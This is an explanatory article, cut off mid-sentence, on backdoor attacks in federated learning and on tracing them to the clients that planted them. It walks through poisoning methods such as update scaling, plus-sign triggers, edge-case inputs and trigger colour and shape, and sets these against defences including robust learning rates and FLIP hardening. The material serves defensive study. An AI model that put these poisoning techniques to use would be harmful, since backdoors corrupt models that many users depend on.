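# Attributing Backdoor Behaviour in Federated Learning to Participating Clients

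## What does it mean to trace a backdoor to a client?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without any of them handing the data over. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed it at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. A keyboard, for example, could learn to predict the next word from what people type while the text stays on the phone. The participants, or clients, send a central server changes to the model instead of data. A client that trains on doctored data returns a change that the server cannot directly check, and a few such clients can plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a wrong answer only when an input carries a pattern the attacker chose. Tracing the backdoor means using whatever the server kept to work out which clients are responsible for it. "Responsible"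 can mean several things here, and a client that is responsible in one sense may not be in another.

### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. In round $t$ the server picks a set of clients $S_t$ and sends them the global model, the shared model whose current weights are $w_t$. Client $k$ trains that model for a while on its own $n_k$ examples, arrives at local weights $w_t^k$, and returns the difference, $\Delta_t^k = w_t^k - w_t$. This difference is the client's update. The server then averages the updates and adds the result to the global model. The standard averaging rule, FedAvg, gives more weight to clients with more data. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, write it as

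$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \, \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k \Delta_t^k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the server's step. With $\eta = 1$ and ten clients holding equal amounts of data, each update enters at a tenth of its length. A malicious client can get round that by multiplying its update by ten before sending it. If the other updates are small, the new global model is then roughly the attacker's own. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) demonstrated this kind of replacement on image classification and word prediction, with a substitute model that did the ordinary task as well as the original.

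Clients rarely hold similar data. Phones, for example, hold their owners' photos and slang. The data are therefore non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), whereas they would be IID if each client's examples were drawn at random from one common pool. McMahan and colleagues treat non-IID data as a basic property of the setting. This matters for tracing because honest clients with different data send different updates.

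### The trojaned sandal

In one experiment, Ozdayi and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing and shoes. A tenth of the clients were malicious. They drew a plus sign five pixels wide in the top left corner of half their sandal pictures and relabelled those pictures as sneakers. The honest clients trained on their unaltered pictures.

The plus sign is the trigger, and a sandal with the plus sign is a triggered input. Its base label is the correct label, "sandal", and its target label is the one the attacker wants, "sneaker". The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model gives the target label. Papers differ slightly on which inputs they count. Ozdayi and colleagues put the trigger only on sandals, whereas *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) counts test inputs of every class except the target class. Leaving out the target class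 makes sense because even a model without a backdoor should label a sneaker with a plus sign "sneaker".

The model classified 1% of the triggered sandals as sneakers with no malicious clients and 100% with them, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 93.5% to 93.4%. General accuracy is therefore the wrong quantity to divide among the clients. A malicious client may even improve accuracy, because it usually trains on its clean pictures as well. We need to attribute the model's response to triggered inputs, which can be expressed as the predicted label or as the loss, a continuous measure of how far the model's probabilities are from a given label. As the model learns the backdoor, the loss of a triggered sandal measured against "sneaker" falls. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, divide the total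 fall of this loss over training, on one detected triggered input, among the clients.

Part of that amount may have nothing to do with an attack. In a second experiment, Ozdayi and colleagues used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, a non-IID case, and the attack aimed to make the model classify a 1 with a plus sign as a 7. With no malicious clients, the model already classified 21.1% of these 1s as 7s, perhaps because a plus sign near the top of a 1 looks like the bar of a 7. The attack raised this to 99.3%.

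### Three questions in one word

Papers on this subject speak of a client's "influence" on the backdoor, and the word covers three questions:

- How far did this client's updates move the model's response to triggered inputs during training?
- Would the backdoor exist without this client?
- Did this client intend it?

An invented example shows how the answers differ. For one trojaned sandal, the margin is the model's score for "sneaker" minus its score for "sandal", so the backdoor succeeds if the margin is positive. The margin starts at −4. Most of the honest clients together push it down by 3. Another honest client, a shop that sells almost nothing but sneakers, pushes it up by 2 because its updates make the model more likely to call any shoe a sneaker. A single malicious client pushes it up by 6. The margin ends at +1, so the backdoor works.

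Removing the malicious client gives a final margin of −5, so the backdoor disappears. Removing the shop instead also eliminates the backdoor, with a final margin of −1. Both clients were therefore necessary for the backdoor, although only one was malicious.

If a second malicious client joins with the same doctored pictures, it adds another 6 and brings the margin to +7. Removing either malicious client leaves the margin at +1, still a sneaker, so neither is necessary any longer, although each still adds 6. Only removing both gets rid of the backdoor. The leave-one-out effect is the change in the outcome when one client is removed and training is repeated. Here, its size depends on whether the outcome is the margin, which drops by 6, or the label, which does not change.

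The arithmetic assumes that pushes add up and that the remaining clients would have sent the same updates had one client been absent. In real training, they would have started from different global models and sent different updates. Still, the picture of honest and malicious clients pulling in opposite directions is close to the conjecture of Ozdayi and colleagues, who expected a backdoor to appear when malicious influence on triggered inputs exceeds honest influence.

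Both divergences have appeared in published work. Jia and colleagues scored clients by how much they contributed to reducing the loss, and found that this score alone could not distinguish malicious clients from honest ones with a lot of target-label data, like the sneaker shops in the example. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) shows the other divergence in a related setting, where data owners contribute private datasets to servers that train a model under cryptographic protection. An existing method approximately removes one owner's data from the model and checks whether the wrong answer goes away. This works well against a lone attacker, but *UTrace* shows that, in an idealised case, even exact removal fails badly once the attacker copies the same poison into just two owners' datasets. An attacker who knows that the investigator will use leave-one-out effects can therefore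 easily make every owner look innocent by duplicating the poison.

Intent is even harder to establish. Researchers running an experiment can check a tracing method's answers because they assigned the malicious roles themselves, but the server in a deployed system has no record of intent. The threat model of Jia and colleagues includes genuine clients that an attacker has taken over, whose owners may not have intended any attack. A shop that mistakenly tags every sandal with a plus-shaped logo as a sneaker would send much the same update as an attacker who did so deliberately. The US standards institute NIST (2025) cites a related result that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. A client can also be malicious without influencing the model, if the server never selects it.

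A method can therefore measure movement well and still accuse the wrong client. Rose and colleagues note that a false accusation can have legal consequences for an innocent data owner, so they aim to catch as many attackers as possible while keeping the rate of false alarms low. A large influence score is a reason to look at a client more closely, but it doesn't prove that the client is an attacker, because honest clients such as the sneaker shops can also score high.

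### Why tracing is hard

The server sees no training data, only the clients' updates and some records of who took part. An update is a long list of numbers (about 1.2 million for the network in the sandal experiment) with no label showing what the client trained on. Malicious updates also don't have to look strange. In *Never Too Late*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues simulated 100 clients, including three attackers who behaved honestly except in five rounds, when they poisoned their data. The ASR settled at around 94%. On IID data, the average similarity to the global model was 0.951 for the attackers' models and 0.978 for honest clients' models, and a statistical test found no difference between the groups. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since five rounds yield few malicious models to test, but it is consistent with how the attack works, because a client that wants to preserve ordinary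 accuracy has to do mostly ordinary training.

Influence also builds up over time. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives 500 to 10,000 rounds as typical for training across phones. The effect of an update may fade, or later rounds may reinforce it, so a single round's score is weak evidence of a client's influence on the finished model. Only the clients that the server selects affect a round, so two equally malicious clients can have very different influence if one happens to be selected more often.

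When the clients are phones, there may be nobody to trace a backdoor to. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, each phone will probably take part only once in a training task, and the server uses no client identifiers. Tracing is better suited to training among organisations such as hospitals or banks, where there are typically 2 to 100 named clients that can take part in every round. Even there, tracing conflicts with the original design, because an investigator needs to know both the updates and who sent them. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store updates after applying them, and noted that clients could send them without identifying information because averaging does not depend on the source. Secure aggregation, cryptography that shows the server only the sum of the updates, would hide the individual contributions altogether.

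Zeng and colleagues list backdoor inheritance among the main obstacles. Suppose malicious clients poison the global model in round 40. In round 41 an honest client downloads that model, trains it briefly on clean pictures and sends back the result. Its local model will very likely still call a trojaned sandal a sneaker, because it started from a model that did, and the client has no correctly labelled pictures with the plus sign to train it otherwise. A server that tested each client's local model on a trojaned sandal would find the backdoor in nearly all of them. Zeng and colleagues add that a server can also miss malicious clients, since a backdoor can take several rounds to build up and their models from the first attack round may look normal.

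Looking at the update instead of the local model removes some of this trouble. The update is the client's local model minus the model it started from, so if an honest client inherits a backdoor and weakens it slightly, its update points away from the backdoor even though its local model still has it. Inherited backdoors vary a lot in how long they last. NIST reports that most backdoors of this kind fade if the compromised clients stop taking part regularly, but Lian and colleagues cite an attack whose ASR after 120 rounds of purely honest training was still 99.5% on handwritten digits and 57.8% on traffic signs.

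### Tracing afterwards, filtering during training

Most defences work earlier, during training, and try to keep the backdoor out. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) describes a typical filter. In every round, the server checks how well each update aligns with the current global model and whether the signs of the update's largest entries agree with the majority of clients. It discards updates that look unusual on either count and averages the rest. The method in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) uses plain FedAvg for rounds that look reliable and a more cautious procedure for suspicious ones. Other defences don't need to identify malicious clients. For example, the one that Ozdayi and colleagues propose reverses the server's step on every weight where too few clients agree on the direction.

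A filter screens each update before anyone has seen the backdoor work, so it has no triggered input to test. It therefore checks whether the update is abnormal rather than whether it taught the model to misread trojaned sandals. With non-IID data, this check can flag an honest client like the sneaker shop and miss a careful attacker. Jia and colleagues found such defences of limited use when data differ strongly between clients or when many clients are malicious. They also note that one well-known detector, which looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, cannot in principle catch a client that poisons its data and then follows the training procedure faithfully.

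Attribution after the fact starts when someone notices an error, such as the deployed model classifying a sandal as a sneaker. The server then goes back to its checkpoints, the rounds whose global models and updates it stored, to see which clients pushed the model towards that answer. The investigator has a misclassified input, which the filter lacked, and so can trace one prediction instead of searching for odd behaviour in general, without needing to know what the trigger is. NIST calls this kind of work poison forensics and describes it as an additional layer of defence for attacks that get past the others.

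Tracing that starts from a caught error can begin only after the backdoor has done some harm, and an attacker who rarely uses the trigger may never give the investigator an input to work with. The error also has to come from the backdoor. Models misclassify things without any attacker's help, so Rose and colleagues require a tracing service to recognise ordinary mistakes as well as rank suspects. In the digit experiment, even a model that nobody had attacked could have misread a 1 with a plus sign as a 7.

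## When does a backdoor take hold against honest training?

Honest clients outnumber malicious ones in most training rounds, and the server averages all their updates, so a backdoor that survives has outweighed the honest majority, at least on triggered inputs. Ozdayi and colleagues conjecture an explanation. Let $w_{\text{hon}}$ be weights that give a low loss on the main task only, and $w_{\text{adv}}$ weights that give a low loss on both the main task and the backdoor. The combined honest updates move the global model towards $w_{\text{hon}}$, and the combined malicious updates move it towards $w_{\text{adv}}$. If these points differ, the two combined updates will most likely push at least some weights in opposite directions. For example, on a trojaned image of a sandal, the honest updates push the model to predict "sandal" and the malicious ones push it to predict "sneaker". The backdoor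 should appear when the malicious influence exceeds the total honest influence.

The conjecture makes several assumptions:

- Honest clients exert some pull on triggered inputs. They hold no trojaned sandals, so this pull has to come from ordinary pictures.
- Influence adds up, so that one can total it over clients and rounds and compare the two sides on one scale.
- The two sides disagree on some weights because of the backdoor. Honest clients with non-IID data also disagree among themselves, as Ozdayi and colleagues acknowledge, so disagreement doesn't by itself show that there is an attack.
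- The model starts out neutral on triggered inputs. In the earlier invented example, the margin for "sneaker" started at −4 and the honest clients moved it by −1 in total. A malicious push of 4.5 would have been far larger than the honest one and still left the margin at −0.5, with no backdoor.

The assumption about honest pull is the most doubtful. By definition, $w_{\text{adv}}$ performs well on the main task. An honest client that received those weights would already have a low loss on its own images, so its training would change them little.

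The conjecture could also become true by definition. If "influence" means movement of the margin, and the starting margin counts as honest influence, then the final margin is the sum of the honest and malicious influences, so the backdoor must appear when the malicious total is larger. The interesting question is what determines the size of each side's influence.

### A toy model of the trigger's weight

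The following linear model is an invented illustration. Suppose the score for "sneaker" minus the score for "sandal", on a picture of a sandal, is

$$vz - m$$

where $z$ is 1 if the picture has the plus sign and 0 if it doesn't, $v$ is the weight that the model gives to the plus sign, and $m$ is the margin by which honest training has made the model prefer "sandal". The weight $v$ starts at zero, and the backdoor works once $v > m$.

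In a linear model, the gradient for a weight is the prediction error multiplied by the weight's input. Honest clients' pictures never contain the plus sign, so $z = 0$ and the honest gradient for $v$ is zero. Only the malicious clients move $v$. If they make up a share $p$ of the clients in each round, and each pushes $v$ up by $g$, then $v$ grows by $pg$ per round. For any $p$ above zero, it therefore passes $m$ eventually, after $m/(pg)$ rounds. With $g = 1$ and $m = 4$, a malicious share of 10% needs about 40 rounds and a share of 0.1% needs about 4,000.

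Treating the push as constant is a simplification. With the usual logistic loss, the push weakens as the model learns the backdoor, but it stays above half its full strength until $v$ reaches $m$, so the wait could at most double.

For honest clients to win, something has to pull $v$ back down. One candidate is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If it removes a fraction $\lambda$ of $v$ per round, then

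$$v_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,v_t + pg$$

and $v$ stops growing when the push equals the shrinkage, at $v = pg/\lambda$. The backdoor now needs $pg/\lambda > m$. With $\lambda = 0.02$, a malicious share of 10% takes $v$ to 5, which is above 4, and the backdoor starts working in round 80. A share of 5% takes $v$ only to 2.5, so the backdoor never works however long training lasts. The threshold is 8%.

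In both of these cases, the push and the shrinkage end up exactly equal, so a snapshot of one late round would look the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. Accumulated totals for $v$ alone can't show this either, because with a 5% share the malicious clients are ahead by 2.5 and still fail. The totals also have to include $m$, which the honest clients built up from ordinary sandals.

In this model, an attack can partly succeed because some sandals look more like sneakers than others, so the margin $m$ varies from picture to picture. The ASR is the share of triggered sandals whose margin is below $v$.

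Weight decay is far weaker in practice than in this example. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) trained a classifier of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) with a decay coefficient of 0.0001 and an initial learning rate of 0.02. By a rough calculation, these settings shrink a weight by less than 0.1% per round. With the toy model's other numbers unchanged, the threshold would fall below 0.4% of clients. If real attacks need a larger share of clients, weight decay can't be the main reason.

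### Why ordinary pictures push back

In a real image network, the plus sign shares all its weights with other features. The filters that respond to its edges and corners also respond to straps, soles and laces. When honest clients adjust these filters on ordinary pictures, they also change the response to the plus sign. Suppose these changes remove a further fraction $\kappa$ of the trigger's effect per round. The trigger's weight then settles at $pg/(\lambda + \kappa)$, and $\kappa = 0.02$ would restore the 8% threshold even without weight decay.

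Side effects of honest training can also help the attacker. In the earlier example, the sneaker shop's training pushed the model towards labelling trojaned sandals as "sneaker", even though the shop's data contained no plus signs.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honest training does not push against a backdoor. They consider a change $\Delta$ to the weights of one layer in a fully connected network. It must satisfy $\Delta x = 0$ for the signal $x$ that reaches the layer from any ordinary input, and it must alter the layer's output on the attacker's inputs enough to give the wrong answer. If such a change exists, the model gives identical outputs on ordinary data with and without the backdoor, so the honest clients' loss is the same in both cases.

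They show that it does exist under two conditions. The network must have adversarial examples, meaning that small alterations to the attacker's inputs can change its predictions. The signals from all the examples, ordinary and malicious, must also be linearly independent. The size of the smallest such change is then at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}{\rho}$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the alterations, $n$ is the number of attacker's inputs, and $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of signals. If an attacker's input produces nearly the same signal as some combination of ordinary inputs, $\rho$ is close to zero and the bound becomes useless. The attacker may then need a large change to the weights.

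The independence condition is hard to meet because the layer needs at least as many units as there are examples. A layer of 512 units can't meet it for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The theorem therefore describes an extreme case, and in a network of ordinary size, honest clients should still have some influence over the backdoor.

Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found in the same paper that a wider version of an image classifier was easier to backdoor than a narrower one. They also varied the width of a network that judges the sentiment of tweets. The attack succeeded easily at 100 units and above, and became harder below that. Shrinking the network has a drawback as a defence, though, because the small versions were also worse at their main task.

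### How many malicious clients it takes

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested how the share of malicious clients affects a backdoor attack. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The attackers wanted the model to read the 7s of 30 particular writers as 1s, and they enlarged their updates to offset the averaging. There was about one attacker in every round when 3.3% of clients were malicious, and one in every ten rounds when 0.33% were. The attack's success depended largely on the share of malicious clients and declined once that share fell below 1%.

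The attackers in this experiment added no trigger, and honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s by the same writers, so honest training could counteract the backdoor on exactly the inputs under attack. The experiment is therefore not a direct test of the toy model. When Sun and colleagues increased the number of targeted writers from 10 to 50, the backdoor became harder to plant. They explain that a network of fixed size then has more varied handwriting to learn, and that honest clients hold more examples that correct the backdoor. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

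The size of each push matters as well as the number of attackers, as the product $pg$ in the toy model suggests. With one attacker in every round, Sun and colleagues stopped the attack by limiting the length of each client's update to 3, but a limit of 5 was too loose. Most honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit of 3 barely affected accuracy on the main task.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that rarer attackers took longer to plant the backdoor but still succeeded if training ran long enough. They varied the malicious share of clients from 0.5% to 5% and, in separate runs, the frequency of attacks from every round to one round in a hundred. Their result matches the toy model without shrinkage, while the decline that Sun and colleagues saw below 1% looks more like the version with a threshold.

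A likely reason for the difference is that the honest clients in the later experiments held none of the attacker's chosen inputs. However, the two studies also used different tasks and attacks, so the comparison can't show whether this is the cause.

Other figures vary just as much. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the attack still worked against a server that limited the length of updates and added noise, as long as attackers made up at least 5% of a round's participants. Ozdayi and colleagues tested malicious shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, but these tests do little to locate a threshold, because the ASR on the trojaned sandals was already 100% at a 10% share.

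A single critical percentage is unlikely to hold for all attacks, because the threshold in the toy model, $\lambda m/g$, depends on how strongly each attacker pushes, how confidently the model classifies the clean input and how much honest training undoes. These experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used networks that are small by current standards. If the effect of width continues in larger networks, the critical share may be lower there.

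### Inputs that honest clients rarely hold

The toy model implies that an attacker should prefer inputs that honest clients don't have. Earlier work cited by Ozdayi and colleagues supports this, because attacks that merely relabelled ordinary pictures succeeded only if the attacker multiplied its update by a large constant to overcome the honest clients. Ozdayi and colleagues' own attacks, which used a plus sign, worked without this scaling.

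A rare input can work in place of an artificial trigger. Wang and colleagues call natural inputs that are unlikely to occur in the training or test data "edge cases". In one task, the attacker labelled photographs of planes in one airline's livery, which CIFAR-10 doesn't contain, as "truck". In another, the attacker labelled 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s. A person could easily recognise either, but few honest clients, if any, would have examples to train on.

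To test whether the attack worked because the edge cases were rare, Wang and colleagues gave some of them to honest clients with the correct labels. The attacker held all, half or a tenth of the edge cases. In all five tasks, from image classification to predicting the next word on Reddit, the attack weakened as honest clients received more. They attribute this to honest training "erasing" the backdoor. The attack was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of the examples, so a few correct examples don't protect the model.

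If the attacker and the honest clients in this experiment divided a fixed set of pictures between them, an attacker with a tenth of the set also had less poisoned data to train on, which might partly explain why the attack was weaker. The word-prediction task seems to avoid this problem. The attacker wanted the model to complete a sentence about Athens with a negative word, and its data contained the backdoor sentence 100 times. Wang and colleagues created the honest examples separately, by distributing a positive version of the sentence 40,000 or 72,000 times among 80,000 clients. The attack weakened in this task too, so training on the honest examples probably accounts for at least part of the effect.

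### The appearance of the trigger

A trigger can be absent from honest data and still resemble something in it. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) tested this in *Color Matters* with celebrity photographs that the model had to sort by hair colour. Each of the ten clients had 1,000 pictures, and training lasted 200 rounds. Two clients were malicious. Each used an image-editing model to add a mask or sunglasses, in black or white, to 300 of its pictures, and changed their labels from black hair to blond or from blond to black.

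Herath and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger attack against a server that used Multi-Krum, a rule that keeps only the updates closest to the others. The table gives mean ASR in per cent, with standard deviations.

| Trigger and attack | Black, no defence | White, no defence | Black, Multi-Krum | White, Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, black hair to blond | 84.7 ± 11.1 | 91.7 ± 2.1 | 71.8 ± 35.5 | 86.1 ± 11.1 |
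| Mask, blond hair to black | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 91.3 ± 4.2 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 95.5 ± 0.8 |
| Sunglasses, black hair to blond | 87.9 ± 4.4 | 94.1 ± 2.3 | 90.1 ± 2.6 | 96.9 ± 2.2 |
| Sunglasses, blond hair to black | 96.6 ± 1.4 | 93.0 ± 1.1 | 97.7 ± 1.2 | 94.9 ± 1.2 |

In all eight comparisons, white triggers worked better when the target was blond hair and black triggers when it was black hair, with gaps of 2.8 to 14.3 points. The largest gap is the least reliable because results for the black mask in that comparison varied enormously.

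A plausible explanation is that honest clients helped the backdoor by teaching the model that pale areas around the head go with blond hair. A white mask adds a pale area. Herath and colleagues don't report how often a model trained without attackers would mistake black hair for blond in a picture with a white mask. Some of the gap could have existed before the attack, in which case the malicious clients contributed less than the ASR suggests.

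Shape can matter even more than colour. Ozdayi and colleagues tried a plus sign, a square, a copyright logo and an Apple logo as triggers on the sandals. With plain FedAvg, all four gave an ASR between 90% and 100%. When the server clipped the updates and added noise, at the most disruptive setting, the plus sign reached 92.3% and the copyright logo 93.9%, but the square reached only 25.4% and the Apple logo 20.3%. The model had therefore learned some triggers much more firmly than others, despite their similar ASRs under plain FedAvg. The plus sign was in a different corner from the other three, so its result may partly reflect its position, but this doesn't explain why the copyright logo did so much better than the square and the Apple logo, which were in the same corner.

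It is hard to establish that a trigger naturally resembles its target class. In the digit experiment described earlier, the unattacked model classified 21.1% of 1s with a plus sign as 7s, possibly because the two shapes look alike. But Ozdayi and colleagues report an ASR of 0% for the same unattacked condition in their appendix, so the 21.1% may have been an accident of one training run.

### After the attackers leave

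When the malicious clients stop taking part, the toy model loses the push $pg$ but keeps the shrinkage. With a malicious share of 10% and a shrinkage of 2% per round, $v$ starts from its settled value of 5 and drops below the margin of 4 after 12 rounds. With a share of 20%, it starts from 10 and takes 46 rounds. Without any shrinkage, the backdoor would stay indefinitely. How long a backdoor lasts therefore depends on how large $v$ was when the attackers stopped and how quickly honest training happens to shrink it.

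This would explain the wide range of backdoor lifetimes described earlier, but the toy model can't show which of the two causes left one backdoor so much stronger on digits than on traffic signs after 120 rounds of honest training.

When the backdoor is planted probably matters too. Once a model has nearly converged, honest clients have little left to correct, so their updates are small and disturb the backdoor less. Many training schedules also reduce the learning rate over time. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wang and colleagues, it fell by 0.2% per round, which leaves about 37% of the original rate after 500 rounds. Each round of honest training would therefore do less to remove a backdoor planted late.

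Attackers don't need to stay long to have a large effect. *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) compared attackers who each took part in a single round with those who took part in every round, in both cases after the model had converged. With no defence, the single-round attackers reached an ASR of 80.1% on handwritten digits, 96.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 80.5% on CIFAR-10. Constant participation increased these figures to 100%, 99.99% and 84.7%. However, four of the ten participants in a round were malicious, a much larger share than in most of the other experiments.

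### Strengthening the honest side

Honest clients may lose because they have no triggered inputs to learn from, and FLIP, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, tries to supply some. An honest client doesn't have the trigger, so it searches for small patterns that change the current global model's prediction. It adds these patterns to its own clean pictures, keeps the correct labels and trains on the result. In the toy model, the honest data would then include pictures with $z$ close to 1 and the label "sandal", so the honest gradient for $v$ would no longer be zero and would point down.

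Zhang and colleagues analyse this "hardening" for a model with a single linear layer, one honest client and one malicious client. Let $a_t$ be the amount by which hardening changes the global model's score for class $t$ on some input, and let $s_t$ be the probability that the unhardened model gives to that class. If $L$ and $L'$ are the losses without and with hardening, measured against a label $y$, then

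$$L' - L = \log \sum_t s_t e^{a_t} - a_y$$

The sum is a weighted average of the terms $e^{a_t}$, so its logarithm must lie between the smallest and the largest $a_t$. This gives their first theorem:

$$\min_t a_t - a_y \;\le\; L' - L \;\le\; \max_t a_t - a_y$$

For a trojaned picture of a sandal, with "sneaker" as the label $y$, the defender wants the loss to rise. The lower bound on the change in loss can never be above zero, because the smallest $a_t$ can't be larger than the one for "sneaker". It equals zero when hardening lowers the score for "sneaker" at least as much as the score for any other class, so the loss can't fall in that case. The second theorem turns this into a requirement that the pattern the honest client recovers differ from the real trigger by no more than a certain amount at any pixel. For clean pictures, Zhang and colleagues use the upper bound, which limits the damage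 to ordinary accuracy.

The guarantee covers only the direction in which the loss moves, so it is weaker than "provable defence" might suggest. A trojaned sandal whose loss has risen a little may still be classified as "sneaker", so Zhang and colleagues add a filter that rejects low-confidence predictions. An honest client also can't check whether its recovered pattern is close enough to the real trigger without knowing that trigger.

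The experiments are more encouraging. In the setting of the theory, with one honest and one malicious client training a linear model on handwritten digits, hardening reduced the attack success rate from 64.5% to 5.3% when the attacker took part in one round, and from 63.8% to 4.9% when it took part in every round. Accuracy fell by about 4 points in the first case and 2 points in the second.

With 100 clients, deeper networks and single-round attackers, the attack success rate fell from 80.1% to 0.1% on digits, from 96.7% to 3.2% on Fashion-MNIST and from 80.5% to 7.8% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy fell by 1.5 to 4.1 points. Against constant attackers, the attack success rate fell to 1.9%, 17.7% and 22.9% on the same datasets. The confidence filter was active only against constant attackers, so the single-round results are better evidence for the effect of hardening alone.

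This is also the most direct support for the idea that honest and malicious clients compete for influence over the model. The other experiments mostly vary the attack, or the data on both sides at once. Here the number of attackers stayed the same, and changing how honest clients trained was enough to reverse the outcome. But Zhang and colleagues didn't measure either side's influence, so their results can't show whether the backdoor disappears when the honest clients' total influence overtakes the attackers'.

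## How was the balance of honest and malicious influence first measured?

Ozdayi and colleagues conjectured that a backdoor appears when malicious influence outweighs honest influence. To test this, they tried to measure both in the first version of their paper, in July 2020, under plain FedAvg and under their own defence, the robust learning rate (RLR). The formula for influence depends partly on how RLR changes the server's step, so RLR needs explaining first.

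### The robust learning rate

For each weight, the server looks only at the signs of the clients' updates. A client whose update raises the weight counts as +1, and one whose update lowers it counts as −1. The server adds these up and ignores the sign of the total. If the result reaches a threshold θ, the server takes its usual step on that weight. If not, it takes a step of the same size in the opposite direction. If $V_i$ is the total of the signs for weight $i$, the server's step size for that weight is

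$$\eta_{\theta,i} = \begin{cases} -\eta & \text{if } |V_i| < \theta \\ \eta & \text{if } |V_i| \ge \theta \end{cases}$$

Ozdayi and colleagues multiply the FedAvg average for the weight by this step size.

In the sandal experiment, all ten clients took part in every round, one of them was malicious, and θ was 4. A seven-to-three split gives a total of 4 and passes, while a six-to-four split gives 2 and fails. The table shows one weight over three invented rounds with $\eta = 1$. Each honest client moves the weight up or down by 0.02, and the malicious client raises it by 0.30, which makes the model more likely to classify a trojaned sandal as a sneaker.

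| Updates to the weight | Total of signs | FedAvg step | RLR step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 4 up, 5 down. Malicious: 1 up | 0 | +0.028 | −0.028 |
| Honest: 1 up, 8 down. Malicious: 1 up | −6 | +0.016 | +0.016 |
| Honest: 6 up, 4 down. No malicious client | +2 | +0.004 | −0.004 |

When the honest clients are split, the reversal makes the malicious update move the weight in the opposite direction from the one the attacker intended. When eight of the nine honest clients try to lower the weight, the total is large enough for an ordinary step. But that step is still the average of all the updates, and the malicious update is large enough to make the average positive, so the weight rises.

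To achieve this, the malicious client has to change the weight more than seven times as much as an honest one does. Limiting the length of updates makes that harder, and Ozdayi and colleagues combine RLR with such a limit in some of their runs. Under a later sign-voting rule, *FedSECA* (2025), the server elects a sign for each weight and aggregates only the updates that agree with it, so a vote for "down" would exclude the +0.30 altogether.

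The round without a malicious client shows the drawback of RLR. The honest clients disagreed slightly, as they often do, and the server moved the weight in the direction that most of them opposed.

Ozdayi and colleagues explain the reversal with a simple case. Suppose each client takes one step of gradient descent on all its data, so that its update is minus the gradient of its loss. Adding the average update then lowers the clients' average loss, and subtracting it raises that loss. On weights where the clients disagree, the server therefore moves the weights in the direction that raises the average loss. It does so without identifying a malicious client or establishing that there is one.

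### Choosing the threshold

Ozdayi and colleagues say that θ could lie anywhere from $KF + 1$ to $K - KF$, where $K$ is the number of clients in a round and $F$ is the malicious share. In the sandal experiment, that range is 2 to 9. The lower end makes sense because the malicious clients can't reach it by themselves. The upper end looks too high. If nine honest clients all raised a weight and the malicious client lowered it, the total would be 8, so a threshold of 9 would make the server reverse a step on which every honest client agreed.

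They chose a threshold of 4 because it gave the best trade-off between stopping the backdoor and preserving accuracy. In the non-IID digit experiment, the server picked about 34 clients per round, three of them malicious on average, and a threshold of 7 worked similarly well. That threshold required about 60% of the selected clients to agree, compared with 70% in the sandal experiment.

The toy model from the previous section suggests why RLR might work. In that model, only malicious clients move the trigger's weight $v$, so a single one gives a total of 1, which is below 4, and the server reverses the push in every round. In real networks, honest training also changes nearly every weight a little. If the nine honest signs were coin flips, the server would reverse its step in about 66% of rounds and leave the attacker's push intact in the rest. The weight would still drift away from the backdoor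 on average, provided the malicious push was several times larger than the honest noise.

The same arithmetic raises a problem for the rule's convergence theorem, which assumes that the probability of a reversal is below 0.25 for every weight in every round. Ozdayi and colleagues consider this reasonable when attackers are a minority and honest clients agree often enough. But if honest clients' signs were as random as coin flips, the assumption would fail even without an attacker, and those signs probably become more random as the model converges and there is less left to learn. The theorem's bound also contains a constant term that longer training doesn't reduce, so it doesn't show that the gradient reaches zero.

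### Finding the weights that matter

Most of the network's weights probably matter little to any one answer. After each round, Ozdayi and colleagues looked for the weights that mattered most to two ways of labelling the same triggered inputs. The adversarial mapping labels a trojaned sandal a "sneaker", and the honest mapping labels it a "sandal".

To rank the weights, they used the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information matrix. Fisher information is a statistical measure of how sensitive a model's probabilities are to its parameters, and the diagonal gives one value per weight. In its usual form, for $N$ triggered inputs $x_n$ and a label $y$, the value for weight $i$ is

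$$F_i(y) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( \frac{\partial \log p_w(y \mid x_n)}{\partial w_i} \right)^2$$

where $p_w(y \mid x_n)$ is the probability that the model gives to label $y$. A high value means that a small change in the weight would change the log-probability a lot. Ozdayi and colleagues computed these values once with every triggered input labelled "sneaker" and once with every one labelled "sandal", and kept the 100 highest-ranked weights each time. That is less than a hundredth of one per cent of the network. They could do this only because they had planted the trigger themselves and could make as many triggered inputs as they liked.

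Squaring the derivative removes its sign. The Fisher value therefore shows that a weight matters to "sneaker" but not whether raising it makes "sneaker" more or less likely. For that, one has to check which way the weight actually moved during the round. Ozdayi and colleagues sort the weights on both lists accordingly:

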